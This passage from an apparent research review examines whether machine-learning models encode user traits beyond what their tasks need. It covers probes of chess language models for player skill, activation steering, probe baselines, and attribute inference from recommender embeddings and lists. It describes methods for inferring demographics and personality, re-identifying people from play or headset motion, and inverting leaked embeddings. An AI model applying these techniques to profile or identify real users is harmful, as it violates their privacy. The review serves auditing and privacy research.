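The example shows the main difficulty with this approach, which is that a broad commercial objective makes almost any trait count as needed. Loneliness, debt and a recent bereavement may all affect how long people watch or how much they spend, and a model meant to maximise revenue will usually do a little worse if it doesn't use them. The test can only show whether performance depends on a trait, not whether the performance is worth having. Finding that a task needs a trait may be a reason to object to the task.

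Defining the task very narrowly has the opposite problem. Biega and colleagues point out that a recommender can deliver a basic service without collecting any personal data. If the task is just to show some films, any data about the user is more than the task needs.

So a lot depends on who defines the task. Engineers tend to use the training objective, which is precise and easy to test against. But they often choose an objective because the logs already contain the data for it, and any trait that lowers the training error by more than the agreed amount then counts as needed. A company's managers are more likely to name growth or revenue, with the result just described. They can also restate the purpose after an unwelcome finding, so an outside tester should use the purpose the company published before the test began.

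Users would probably give the strictest and most varied definitions of what the task needs. Someone who wants a good film tonight has not obviously asked for a system that tracks their sleep, while someone else might like it to notice that they are tired and suggest something short. Users' definitions are the closest to what the service is supposedly for, but measuring them requires surveys or explicit choices.

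A regulator can fix one definition in advance and apply it to every company, so that companies can't restate it. However, Leysen and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of necessity would be difficult to implement, because what is necessary changes with the model, the measure and the user. A regulator can also rule on the purpose itself. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), a legal study written under the directive that preceded Europe's current data protection law, cites the view that an excessive purpose gives a company no valid legal ground even when users have consented.

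A tester should report the verdict under at least two definitions of the task, such as the company's published purpose and a narrower one that users would recognise. If the verdict is "surplus" under both, the choice of definition hardly matters. If the verdicts differ, the finding is that the verdict depends on how the task is defined.

### What performance-based studies have found

Most studies that use performance to measure what a task needs reduce the data a system receives rather than the traits it encodes. How much data a task needs is a related but easier question, and the results are useful mainly for showing how hard "need" is to define.

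Using data from about 2,500 users of a film-rating site, Biega and colleagues gave two kinds of recommender only a few ratings from each test user. In the best cases, withholding 90 per cent of the test users' data increased the typical error by only 0.025 stars. But the systems had trained on other users' full records, so the study doesn't show what would happen if everyone shared less. Small errors were also easier to achieve because 61 per cent of the ratings were 3, 3.5 or 4 stars.

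Biega and colleagues distinguished a global standard, which requires performance to hold up on average, from a per-user standard, which requires it to hold up for every user. The average concealed large losses in performance for some users, and the characteristics they examined, such as the number of ratings and the variety of genres, explained little of the variation. For one recommender, the users whose predictions had been most accurate tended to lose the most. Biega and colleagues take this to mean that underserved users suffer most, which seems backwards, since accurate predictions mean that the system had served those users well. They also worry that minorities may have to disclose more to get equally good service, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

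A system needs more information from some people than from others. *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan if 1.0 × job − 0.5 × location + 0.5 × income is at least zero, where every value lies between −1 and 1. An applicant with a job score of 1.0 is certain of approval, because the other two terms can subtract at most 1. An applicant with a job score of −0.9 also has to reveal their location score, and if it is 1.0, refusal is certain whatever their income. Tran and Fioretto define a core feature set as a set of disclosed facts that fixes the model's decision with probability at least 1 − *δ*, whatever the undisclosed facts are. In their tests, people could sometimes disclose as little as 10 per cent of their information with no loss of accuracy.

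In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest set of training data entries that would keep a model's loss of performance within a chosen limit. For records of 11,162 bank customers, keeping 18.75 per cent of the entries reduced accuracy by 2 per cent. When they ran the same search five times, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, the two most similar results overlapped by only 25.5 per cent, so no single set of data was necessary and many would do.

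The same thing could easily happen with traits. If age and occupation can stand in for each other, removing either one will barely affect performance, and both will appear surplus in the test, even though removing both might reduce performance a lot. A tester should therefore remove related traits together as well as one at a time.

Holding less data does not reliably give people the privacy they expect. Ganesh and colleagues tried to match people's full records to the reduced ones, and to fill in the missing entries from general statistics. In a dataset of handwritten digits, which has many features per image, matching still succeeded almost every time after most of their methods had cut the data to about a fifth. Dropping the least useful features, the most familiar way to minimise data, did little to prevent matching in either of their two datasets, because the remaining features could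 still identify individual records. Biega and colleagues similarly found that even when they kept only three randomly chosen film ratings per person, about two films on average were enough to distinguish someone from the other users.

Counting inputs is therefore a poor way to measure what a system can infer about its users. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) proposes editing trained models to use as few inputs as possible, which gives an auditor a number to check. But Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, call the number of features a naive measure of privacy risk, because features are correlated and the remaining ones can reveal those that were removed. They consider the success of actual inference attacks more informative, but warn that nobody knows how close a given attack comes to the best possible one. Systems that perform equally well can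 also carry different privacy risks. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, found that three kinds of map served a simulated household robot equally well but differed widely in how easily an attacker could match them to a particular home.

Newer work considers privacy from the start. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) studies software that detects unusual events in video. It measures both task performance and privacy leakage for each way of reducing the data, and looks for settings where neither can improve without worsening the other. Ganesh and colleagues made a smaller change to their own method, penalizing features with many distinct values because these identify people most easily. On the handwritten digits, this more than halved the risk of re-identification at the same accuracy.

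## Reading user traits inside a model: game-playing systems

Chess is the easiest setting for learning how to find a user trait inside a model, because players' ratings measure their skill well. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three quarters of the time. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on games from Lichess, an online chess site, and looked inside them for information about the players' ratings.

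The models learned to predict the next character using only the text of each game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Karvonen did not give them the ratings, the rules or a picture of the board. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. The traits studied were those of the players in the records, not of people using the model, but the method would be the same for users.

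### The probe, step by step

A tester starts by collecting examples whose labels come from an independent source. Karvonen used 10,000 games to train the probes and another 10,000 to test them, none of which the models had trained on. Each game's label was the rating of the player with the white pieces.

The tester then runs the games through the model and records its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next (512 per layer in this model). Karvonen used activations from turns 25 to 35, because the first few moves of a game reveal little about skill.

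The next step is to train the probe. Suppose that it has to sort players into a weak group and a strong group. It multiplies the activations by a table of weights and turns the results into probabilities:

**p** = softmax(**a***W*)

Here **a** is the list of 512 activations, *W* is a 512 by 2 table of weights, and **p** holds the two probabilities. Each column of *W* gives a score for one group. If the weak group scores 0.6 and the strong group 2.0, the probability that the player is strong is e^2.0 / (e^0.6 + e^2.0), or about 0.80. Training changes only *W*, not the chess model. Karvonen trained a separate probe for each layer.

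Finally, the tester runs the probe on the games held back for testing and compares its score with a baseline. Karvonen's baseline was the same kind of probe on a network of the same design with random weights.

Karvonen first tried to predict White's exact rating. The probe was off by 150 points on average, while a probe on the untrained network was off by 215. An error of 150 is not very impressive, because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, and always guessing 1725 would have given an error of at most 175 points in those games.

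Karvonen then kept only players rated below 1550 or above 2050, and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time, against 69.3 per cent for a probe on the untrained network. For a smaller, 8-layer model, the figures were 88.6 and 70.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the trained models encode skill, or something close to it. But the test leaves out the middle of the range, where most players are, so a probe is unlikely to place a typical player this reliably.

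### Why an untrained network scores so well

If the two groups were equally large, guessing would be right half the time, so a probe on an untrained network seems to do almost 20 points better than chance. This is possible because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. Each number in an untrained layer is a random weighted sum of the layer's inputs, so similar inputs give similar sums. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that a series of such layers roughly preserves the distances between inputs. If weak and strong players' games differ as text, they will still differ after passing through the network, and the probe can learn to use the difference.

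Games played at different skill levels differ as text. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a method that sorts games by skill with n-gram models, which learn only from short runs of moves. It trains one model per skill level and assigns each game to the level whose model gives the game's moves the highest probability. The method is simple and uses no neural network, so a tester could use it as a further baseline.

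Training the network cut the probe's errors by more than two thirds, from 30.7 per cent of players to 9.5 per cent.

In other fields, training sometimes gives little or no advantage. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports probes on a network that designs molecules. The probes predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares six models of brain recordings with untrained copies. Three of the six did no better than their untrained copies at recognising emotion, which is closer than chess skill to the traits that people worry about.

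The same EEG study found that untrained networks also differ from one another. On a scale that runs to 1, two random copies of the same design differed by 0.03 on average and by at most 0.115. Karvonen's 21-point gap is too large for this to matter much, but a tester who finds a gap of three or four points should repeat the baseline with several random copies.

### Changing the trait inside the model

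To find out whether the model used its information about skill, Karvonen changed it. The first step was to average the activations from 2,000 games by strong players, do the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, **v**, is a list of 512 numbers that points from weak play towards strong play. Karvonen then added a multiple of it to the model's activations **x** while the model was choosing its moves:

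**x′** = **x** + *α***v**

A positive *α* should make the model play as if the player were stronger, and a negative *α* as if the player were weaker. If *α* is too large, the model produces illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used only settings at which more than 98 per cent of moves were legal.

The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position, and others from boards scrambled by 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win.

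| Model and starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, scrambled | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, scrambled | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Good players don't open with 20 random moves, so a model trained to predict human moves may predict bad ones on the scrambled boards. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, proposes this explanation. The probe supports it, having classified White as weak in 99.4 per cent of 4,000 scrambled games. Adding the skill direction seems to have restored some ability that the model had but was not using.

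The drop in win rate after subtracting the direction is weak evidence on its own, because almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is much harder to produce by accident. Still, Karvonen reports no comparison with a random direction of the same size, and the table shows the best of the settings tried, which may exaggerate the small gain on normal boards. Because the direction is a difference between averages, it also includes everything else that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, such as tidier positions. Karvonen acknowledges in an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), that the model may have learned a feature that is only correlated with skill. Even so, the model probably uses an estimate of skill when it picks a move. The evidence of use is stronger here than for the Overcooked agents,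 where researchers had to infer it from behaviour.

### When encoding and use come apart

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a chess model that predicts the move a human of a given strength would make, including mistakes. The model receives the position and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands. Because it is given the ratings and does not infer them, it can't show that a model has learned a user trait on its own, but it is useful for studying how a model's behaviour can change while the information inside it stays the same.

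In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated why Maia-2 plays badly at low ratings. A low setting might remove information about threats from the model's representations, or leave it there but change how the model uses it. The researchers trained probes to read 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. On balanced sets of positions, where guessing would be right half the time, the probes averaged about 96 per cent accuracy at every rating. For a typical fact, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings.

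Maia-2's move quality changed greatly with rating. Jiao and colleagues used 1.15 million positions in which the model blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. On test positions from this set, it chose the best move 14.4 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4 per cent of the time between 1800 and 1999. The gap is this large partly because they selected positions that would show it, but it leaves little doubt that the same facts can be readable inside the model while its play differs greatly.

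They then froze the rest of the model and retrained only the last layer, which turns the representation into a move. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The share still reached 80.0 per cent when the new layer was trained only on representations from the highest rating, so most of the information needed for a good move was present at low ratings in much the same form as at the highest. In another experiment, they used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to the relevant fact. Strengthening those features raised the share to 42.7 per cent, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent. Karvonen's experiment would have benefited from a similar comparison with random features.

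The 82.8 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because the choice of test positions revealed part of the answer. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each of 71 facts and tested it on positions where the best move was a response to that fact. On positions where the best move depended on other facts, these layers did worse than the original in every rating group except the lowest.

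The model's knowledge of simple facts about the board may stay constant across ratings while its assessment of the position does not. Jiao and colleagues report no untrained baseline for the 172 facts, which follow directly from the board the model receives as input. Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall judgement of which side stands better, and that became easier to read as the rating rose.

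Maia-2 held information about the threats it ignored when playing at a low rating, though a person watching it play would have concluded otherwise. Similarly, a game that treats all its players alike may still encode how they differ.

An intervention can also fail to show an effect even when a network uses the information being tested. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine. Probes could read something about the opponent's coming replies from the network. Cruz then replaced parts of its activations with those from a slightly altered position, and found no clear sign that the replies directly affected its choice of move. Cruz suggests that the information may act indirectly, in ways this method doesn't capture, so it is still unclear whether the network uses it.

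### How probes mislead, and what to do about it

A probe that is too powerful can learn the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this with a language model and the task of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they built a control task in which every word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No representation contains those labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined

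selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could memorise far more of the random ones. Shrinking its middle layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its score on the random labels to 80.6 per cent and barely changed its score on the real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still recommends this method.

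A tester can give each player a random label and keep it for all of that player's games. A probe that predicts these labels well is recognising individual players, and a probe for skill might be doing the same. The simplest protection is to put all of a player's games in either the training set or the test set.

Selectivity isn't a perfect guide. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74 per cent on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due entirely to the probe. I would therefore hesitate to discard a probe for low selectivity alone, but a linear probe with high selectivity is safer evidence.

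Choosing the wrong baseline is probably the more common mistake. Guessing is too easy to beat, as the untrained chess networks show. Beating an untrained network shows only that training made the trait easier to read, and the trait may still be irrelevant to the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) offers a remedy. The researchers took models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and trained a twin only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help it. Probes read tense from the twin almost as well as from the ordinary model (82.8 against 82.9 per cent for one design). Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, that design's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

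A tester could likewise train a twin of a chess model on games by players from one narrow band of ratings. If a probe could read skill from the twin as easily as from the original, then the information about skill did not come from learning to tell strong players from weak ones.

Labels can also be confounded with other variables. Tang and colleagues note that games between players of similar skill vastly outnumber uneven ones on Lichess, so a probe trained on White's rating may be detecting Black's. They also note that Lichess rates fast and slow games separately, and the same number means different things in each. If a dataset mixes the two, a probe may partly detect the speed of the game.

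A good remedy is to shuffle the labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to language models, where the outcome depended partly on the position in a chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels among cases at the same position preserved whatever position alone could predict. All 50 probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. In chess, a tester could shuffle White's ratings among games in which Black's rating was about the same. If the probe did no better on the real ratings than on the shuffled ones, it would have learned nothing about White beyond what Black's rating could predict.

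To test whether a model needs a trait, a tester can delete the direction that a probe found for it. The tester should then train a new probe, as the title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) advises, because other directions may carry the same information.

Traits that nobody thought to test are the hardest to find, because a probe needs labels. Sparse autoencoders help somewhat, since they break a representation into features without a list of traits to look for. A model's performance can also suggest that it has learned such traits. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves in a standard test. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings, yet its predictions improved substantially when it also received the last seven positions. Some of that improvement must come from plans already under way on the board, but Monroe and colleagues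 also mention that players reveal weaknesses as they play. If a user's past actions still improve predictions after the model has been given the obvious trait, a tester has reason to look for others.

### Is the chess model's estimate off-task?

An estimate of players' skill is probably not more than Karvonen's task needs, because predicting human moves depends on skill. Before Maia-2 there were separate models for different ratings, and Tang and colleagues compared them. The model for players rated about 1100 predicted 51.5 per cent of the moves of players below 1600, but only 45.9 per cent of the moves of players above 2000. The model for players rated about 1900 predicted 48.5 and 53.2 per cent respectively. Using the model for the wrong level therefore lowered accuracy by three percentage points for the weaker players and by more than seven for the stronger ones. In Maia-2, changing the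 player's rating changed the predicted move up to 22 per cent of the time, and changing the opponent's rating did so up to 6 per cent of the time.

Karvonen did not test how much worse the model predicts when its information about skill is removed, so nobody can say firmly whether the task needs that information. The drop might be smaller than the Maia figures suggest, because many characters in a game record, such as spaces and move numbers, are the same for every player.

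But if someone uses the same model as an opponent that is supposed to win, it doesn't need to estimate how weak the player is, and the estimate appears to make it play worse. On scrambled boards, counteracting the estimate more than doubled the model's win rate. The chess case is therefore best treated as proof that a narrow system can learn a human trait from behaviour without anyone labelling it, and as an example of how to test for one, but it is weak evidence that systems learn more than their tasks need.

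### What games reveal besides skill

A player's moves can also reveal who they are. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models tuned to individual players. A researcher can identify an unknown player by finding which model best predicts their moves. With 400 candidates and 100 games, this method was right 98.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose slightly, to 98.9 per cent, when the researchers used only serious mistakes, so people seem to be especially recognisable by their errors. With only 10 games and the first 30 half-moves of each excluded, accuracy fell to 11 per cent.

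*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) reports a method that works with many more candidates. Given 100 games by one player, it identified that player among 2,844 candidates 86 per cent of the time, without seeing the opening moves, which players often repeat from memory. The researchers also tested it among players with similar ratings to check that it was not just sorting people by skill.

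It is harder to say what makes a player recognisable. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents agreed that professionals can be recognised from their moves alone, but experts often disagree about which aspects of play matter most. A model could therefore encode a player's identity without encoding any trait that people have a name for. These studies show that systems built to identify players from their moves can do so, but not that an ordinary chess program encodes identity. They also did not measure personality or mood.

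Body movement may be even more revealing. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on five minutes of movement per person, recorded in a rhythm game in which players swing at approaching blocks. It picked the right player out of more than 55,000 with 94 per cent accuracy from 100 seconds of movement and 73 per cent accuracy from 10 seconds. A virtual-reality game has to track the head and hands to work at all, so collecting less data would be difficult. This study too shows what the data allows, not what a headset maker's models contain.

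Game companies run models of their players, mostly deliberately designed ones. Microsoft's TrueSkill, which Xbox has used for matchmaking since the 2000s, estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Activision has said that matchmaking in its Call of Duty games factors in players' past performance. Google Analytics, a commercial service available to makers of games and other apps, predicts which users are likely to buy something or stop using the app within the next week. The purposes of these systems are public, but outsiders can't see what else their representations encode.

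Patents and research describe more than companies admit to doing. In 2017 Activision received a patent on matchmaking that encourages purchases, for example by pairing a new player with an expert who uses an item the new player might want to buy. The company said the work was exploratory and no game used it. The same year, Chen, Xue and colleagues proposed in *EOMM* to match players in ways that make them less likely to quit, even if the matches were less balanced. They tested the idea in simulations based on data from an Electronic Arts game, but the simulations do not show that the company used it on live players.

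Encoding how a player reacts to losing would help a matchmaker of that kind, although it could arrange fair matches without this information.

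## Testing recommender systems for hidden user traits

To test whether a recommender has learned a user's age, mood or personality, researchers have to find users who will disclose the trait, because these traits have no published record like the player ratings Karvonen could use to check a chess model. They must then choose between looking inside the model and looking only at its recommendations. Almost all the tests so far concern demographic traits.

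### Why similar users drift together

In a recommender that places users and films in one space, the positions start out random, and training moves them. Each time someone watches a film, the user's position takes a small step:

**u** ← **u** + *η*(*y* − **u**·**v**)**v**

Here **u** is the user's position, **v** is the film's position, **u**·**v** is the predicted match between them, *y* is 1 if the user watched the film and 0 if not, and *η* is the step size. The film's position is updated by the same rule, with **u** and **v** swapped.

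Suppose two people watch the same film, and ignore the film's own movement for a moment. Subtracting one update from the other shows what happens to the gap between them, **g** = **u**₁ − **u**₂:

**g** ← **g** − *η*(**g**·**v**)**v**

The gap between the two people shrinks along the direction of the film and stays the same at right angles to it. If they start at (0.1, −0.2) and (−0.3, 0.1), the film is at (0.8, 0.4) and *η* is 0.1, the distance between them falls from 0.500 to 0.492. This change is very small, but people make hundreds of choices. If fifteen-year-olds tend to watch the same films, each of those films moves them slightly closer together, and they gather in one part of the space even though nobody supplied their ages.

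Only traits that affect people's choices can leave this kind of trace. Neighbours may also have something in common other than the trait being tested. For example, a parent whose children use the account will end up close to other people's children.

### Two tests

A company that runs a recommender, or a partner that has its embeddings, can test it for hidden user traits with attribute inference, which means using a system's representations or outputs to predict a trait the user hasn't disclosed. The tester trains a probe on the embeddings of users who have disclosed the trait.

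An untrained copy of the model is a weaker baseline here than it was for chess. Many recommenders look up each user's embedding in a table that holds only random numbers before training, so an untrained copy contains no information about anyone, and almost any probe of the trained embeddings will beat it. A more demanding baseline is a plain summary of the same histories, such as the number of films each person watched in each genre. If a probe does better on the embeddings than on the summary, training has made the trait easier to read than simple counting would.

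The other test uses only the recommendation lists. It suits a partner that displays the lists on its own site, or a researcher who has received copies from users. Its result is weaker evidence about the model, whether or not the test finds a trait. The experiments by Vassøy and colleagues showed that a model can encode a trait that its lists barely reveal, and that lists can differ between groups even without a learned user model.

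### What the lists reveal

In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how much of a person's profile an analyst could reconstruct from twenty recommendations. They trained a recommender on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings from users who had stated their gender, age group (one of seven) and occupation (one of 21). They then gave imaginary analysts different amounts of help.

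One analyst saw only which films were on each list. Another also had the recommender's embeddings of those films, as an employee might. The best-informed analyst was an outsider who had obtained the viewing histories of up to 90 per cent of users. This analyst trained several recommenders on those histories, kept the one whose lists best matched the originals, and used its film embeddings to add thirty similar films to each list. A classifier then predicted the traits from the longer list.

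The table shows each analyst's best accuracy. For comparison, it also shows the share of the dataset's 6,040 users who belong to the most common group for each trait: men for gender, people aged 25 to 34 for age, and students for occupation.

| Trait (number of classes) | Commonest group (%) | Lists only (% right) | Lists and film embeddings (% right) | Lists and other users' histories (% right) |
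|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 71.7 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Age group (7) | 34.7 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 46.5 |
| Occupation (21) | 12.6 | 12.8 | 16.7 | 21.4 |

Answering "man" every time is right for 71.7 per cent of these users, so the best-informed analyst's gender accuracy of 76.4 per cent is a gain of less than five points. The same analyst gained about 12 points on age and 9 on occupation, but was still wrong about most people on each of those traits. An analyst with only the lists gained almost nothing on any of the three.

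The last column is also the weakest evidence about the recommender itself, because that analyst had built a second model from other people's histories. The column before it used film embeddings from the recommender under test, but the gains were only two to four points, and the embeddings represented recommended films rather than users.

Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is much larger than the other, though. If most users are men, always answering "man" can score higher than a method that correctly identifies many women. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, reports an experiment that helps to distinguish real inference from always choosing the larger group. The recommender was built on a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links such as "this user liked this film". On a smaller MovieLens dataset, Hayder's method inferred gender correctly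 from ten-film lists for 71 per cent of users, which is also the share of men in that dataset. But accuracy fell to 60 per cent when Hayder replaced half of each list with random films, and to 52 per cent when all the films were random. Always answering "man" would have scored 71 per cent each time, so the lists did contain information about gender.

Each of Hayder's runs tested only about a hundred users from that dataset, and the results varied by three or four points between runs. Still, the drop is large enough to show why a tester should report accuracy separately for each group. A tester could instead use the ranking measure from the Amazon study, where random guessing scores 0.5 regardless of group sizes.

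### Item embeddings are a different question

Some recommenders now describe their items with embeddings from a language model, and companies often pass embeddings to outside service providers, believing that nobody can read them. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested that belief for films and books by checking whether an attacker could tell which item an embedding stood for. They did not test whether anyone could read a user's traits.

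Beková and Alves assume that the attacker knows which language model made the embeddings. The attacker uses the same model to embed titles or descriptions from other sources, then ranks them by similarity to the leaked embedding. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct item, so 1 means that the correct item always comes first and 0.5 roughly means second place. With 1,000 films whose embeddings combined title and plot, an attacker who had only a list of titles scored between 0.95 and 1.00, depending on the language model. Beková and Alves then rewrote the plots to leave out titles and names. This cut the score to between 0.12 and 0.17, but an attacker with separately written descriptions still scored between 0.43 and 0.51. The rewritten plots also made the recommender's predictions worse.

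They also found that an attacker who had identified items this way could then identify individual users from a few known ratings. The study bears on user traits because naming the films turns an anonymous-looking history of unlabelled vectors into an ordinary viewing history, from which an analyst can infer whatever traits such histories reveal. That inference does not show whether the recommender itself has learned any of those traits.

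### Looking for features without labels

A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a small network that learns to copy its input by way of a middle layer in which only a few numbers may differ from zero at once. The middle layer is usually wider than the input. For a user embedding **u**, one common version computes

**z** = TopK(ReLU(*W***u** + **c**))

**û** = *D***z** + **b**

where *W*, *D*, **c** and **b** are weights that training adjusts. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest of those that remain. Training makes the copy **û** as close as possible to **u**. Each column of *D* is a direction in the embedding space, so the network has to rebuild every user by adding up a few directions from a large stock. Directions that are useful for rebuilding many users often turn out to match something people can recognise, such as a liking for horror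 films. The numbers in **z** are the features, and they show how much of each direction a user has.

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, applied this to the user embeddings of film recommenders. Each embedding had 1,024 numbers, and the autoencoder had 8,192 features, of which at most 16 could be active for any one user. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, used only 22 features for film embeddings of 20 numbers, and 70 features for music embeddings. They also added a training penalty for any change in the recommender's predicted scores, because the autoencoder's copy of an embedding can be close to the original and still produce different recommendations. Without the penalty, the copies reproduced the original recommendation lists poorly.

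The features were mostly about content. Arviv and colleagues found features for comedy, horror, electronic music, 1990s films and popularity. In their simpler film recommender, the fifty films that most strongly activated the horror feature were all horror films. Spišák and colleagues found features that responded to James Bond, Quentin Tarantino and the Coen brothers. None of the recommenders had received genres or tags, so these patterns came from what people watched and listened to.

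The recommenders may have learned about more than films and music, because two of the studies used methods that could name features only after items. Arviv and colleagues showed a language model the items that activated each feature most, and Spišák and colleagues matched features to the tags that viewers had attached to films. A feature that tracked users' age might well have been labelled "children's films" or "films before 1970". The Amazon study by Kozaczuk and colleagues instead named features from the habits of the people who scored high on them, and it found a faint link with demographic groups.

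A tester looking for features that describe people has to rank users by each feature and compare the ranking with a trait the users have disclosed. With 8,192 features, about 400 would pass a 5 per cent significance test by chance, so the tester should confirm any promising feature on a fresh set of users.

The closest thing to a user trait in these studies is a group of features for women's clothing. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a recommender on Amazon fashion purchases and ratings and extracted 50 features from its item embeddings. Six responded to dresses, lingerie and other women's products. They then changed the strength of those six features for 50 users and compared the top 50 recommendations. Strengthening the features by half raised the share of women's products from 53 to 54 per cent, and halving them lowered it to 52 per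 cent. About 97 per cent of each list stayed the same.

They call this a gender-sensitive axis, but also conclude that the features encode preferences for particular kinds of women's clothing more than a general label for gender. The evidence better supports the second reading. Weakening the features made bras and lingerie rarer and jeans more common, as expected if the features encode preferences for certain products, and the experiment used no information about the shoppers' own gender. A man who buys presents for his wife would activate the same features. The shift is also small, so a comparison with six randomly chosen features would have been useful.

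Other interventions had larger effects. Spišák and colleagues blended a chosen feature into a user's profile, making the new profile (1 − *α*) times the old one plus *α* times the feature. For one user who loved classic Hollywood films, blending in the "David Lynch" feature with *α* set to 0.15 added *Mulholland Drive* to the recommendations, and doing the same with "love story" added *Titanic* and *Casablanca*. Across many users, the method worked well with one type of recommender and badly with another, where one way of choosing the feature failed completely. Arviv and colleagues altered an item instead of a user's profile. They strengthened one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding, and the system then recommended him to fans of metal and electronic music who had shown no interest in him.

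These experiments show that people can steer a recommender by adjusting its features. They are weak evidence that the recommender uses a hidden trait of its users, because if a feature is identified by the films it promotes, strengthening it will promote those films. To test whether the recommender uses such a trait, researchers would first find a feature that predicts a disclosed trait among people with similar viewing histories. They would then weaken that feature and check whether these people's recommendations change more than they do after an equally large change to random features.

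### Personality and mood

The best-known evidence on psychological traits comes from *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers and used these to predict, among other things, scores on a questionnaire measuring the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The correlations between predicted and measured scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.43 and were highest for openness.

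Later work suggests that predictions from such data can't get much more accurate than this. In *Predicting the Big 5 Personality Traits from Digital Footprints on Social Media*, Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) pooled studies of many kinds of social media data and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variance in a trait between people. Predictions this accurate are useful to an advertiser choosing among millions of people, but they are a poor guide to any one person.

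These studies show that personality can be partly inferred from the data, but not that a recommender has learned it. Kosinski and colleagues compressed the Likes using a method closely related to how a simple recommender builds its embeddings, so a recommender trained on Likes may well encode some information about personality too. But they built their model to predict traits, and nobody was using it to choose what people saw.

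Shopping data seem to reveal less, at least in small samples. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate the Big Five personality traits of 46 people from their Amazon browsing. For each click, the model reconstructed what else was on the page and inferred why the person made that choice. It then wrote seven personality sketches that could explain the behaviour and averaged their scores, leaning towards published population averages when the evidence was weak. The scores were off by an average of 0.762 on a five-point scale, slightly better than the 0.836 from giving everyone the published averages.

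However, giving everyone the average scores of these 46 people was off by only 0.662, so much of the improvement may have come from better averages rather than from telling people apart. The correlation between predictions and people's real scores averaged 0.10, with an uncertainty range that included zero. When the language model relied on a single sketch, the average correlation was slightly negative. Chen and colleagues blame stereotypes, such as reading every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

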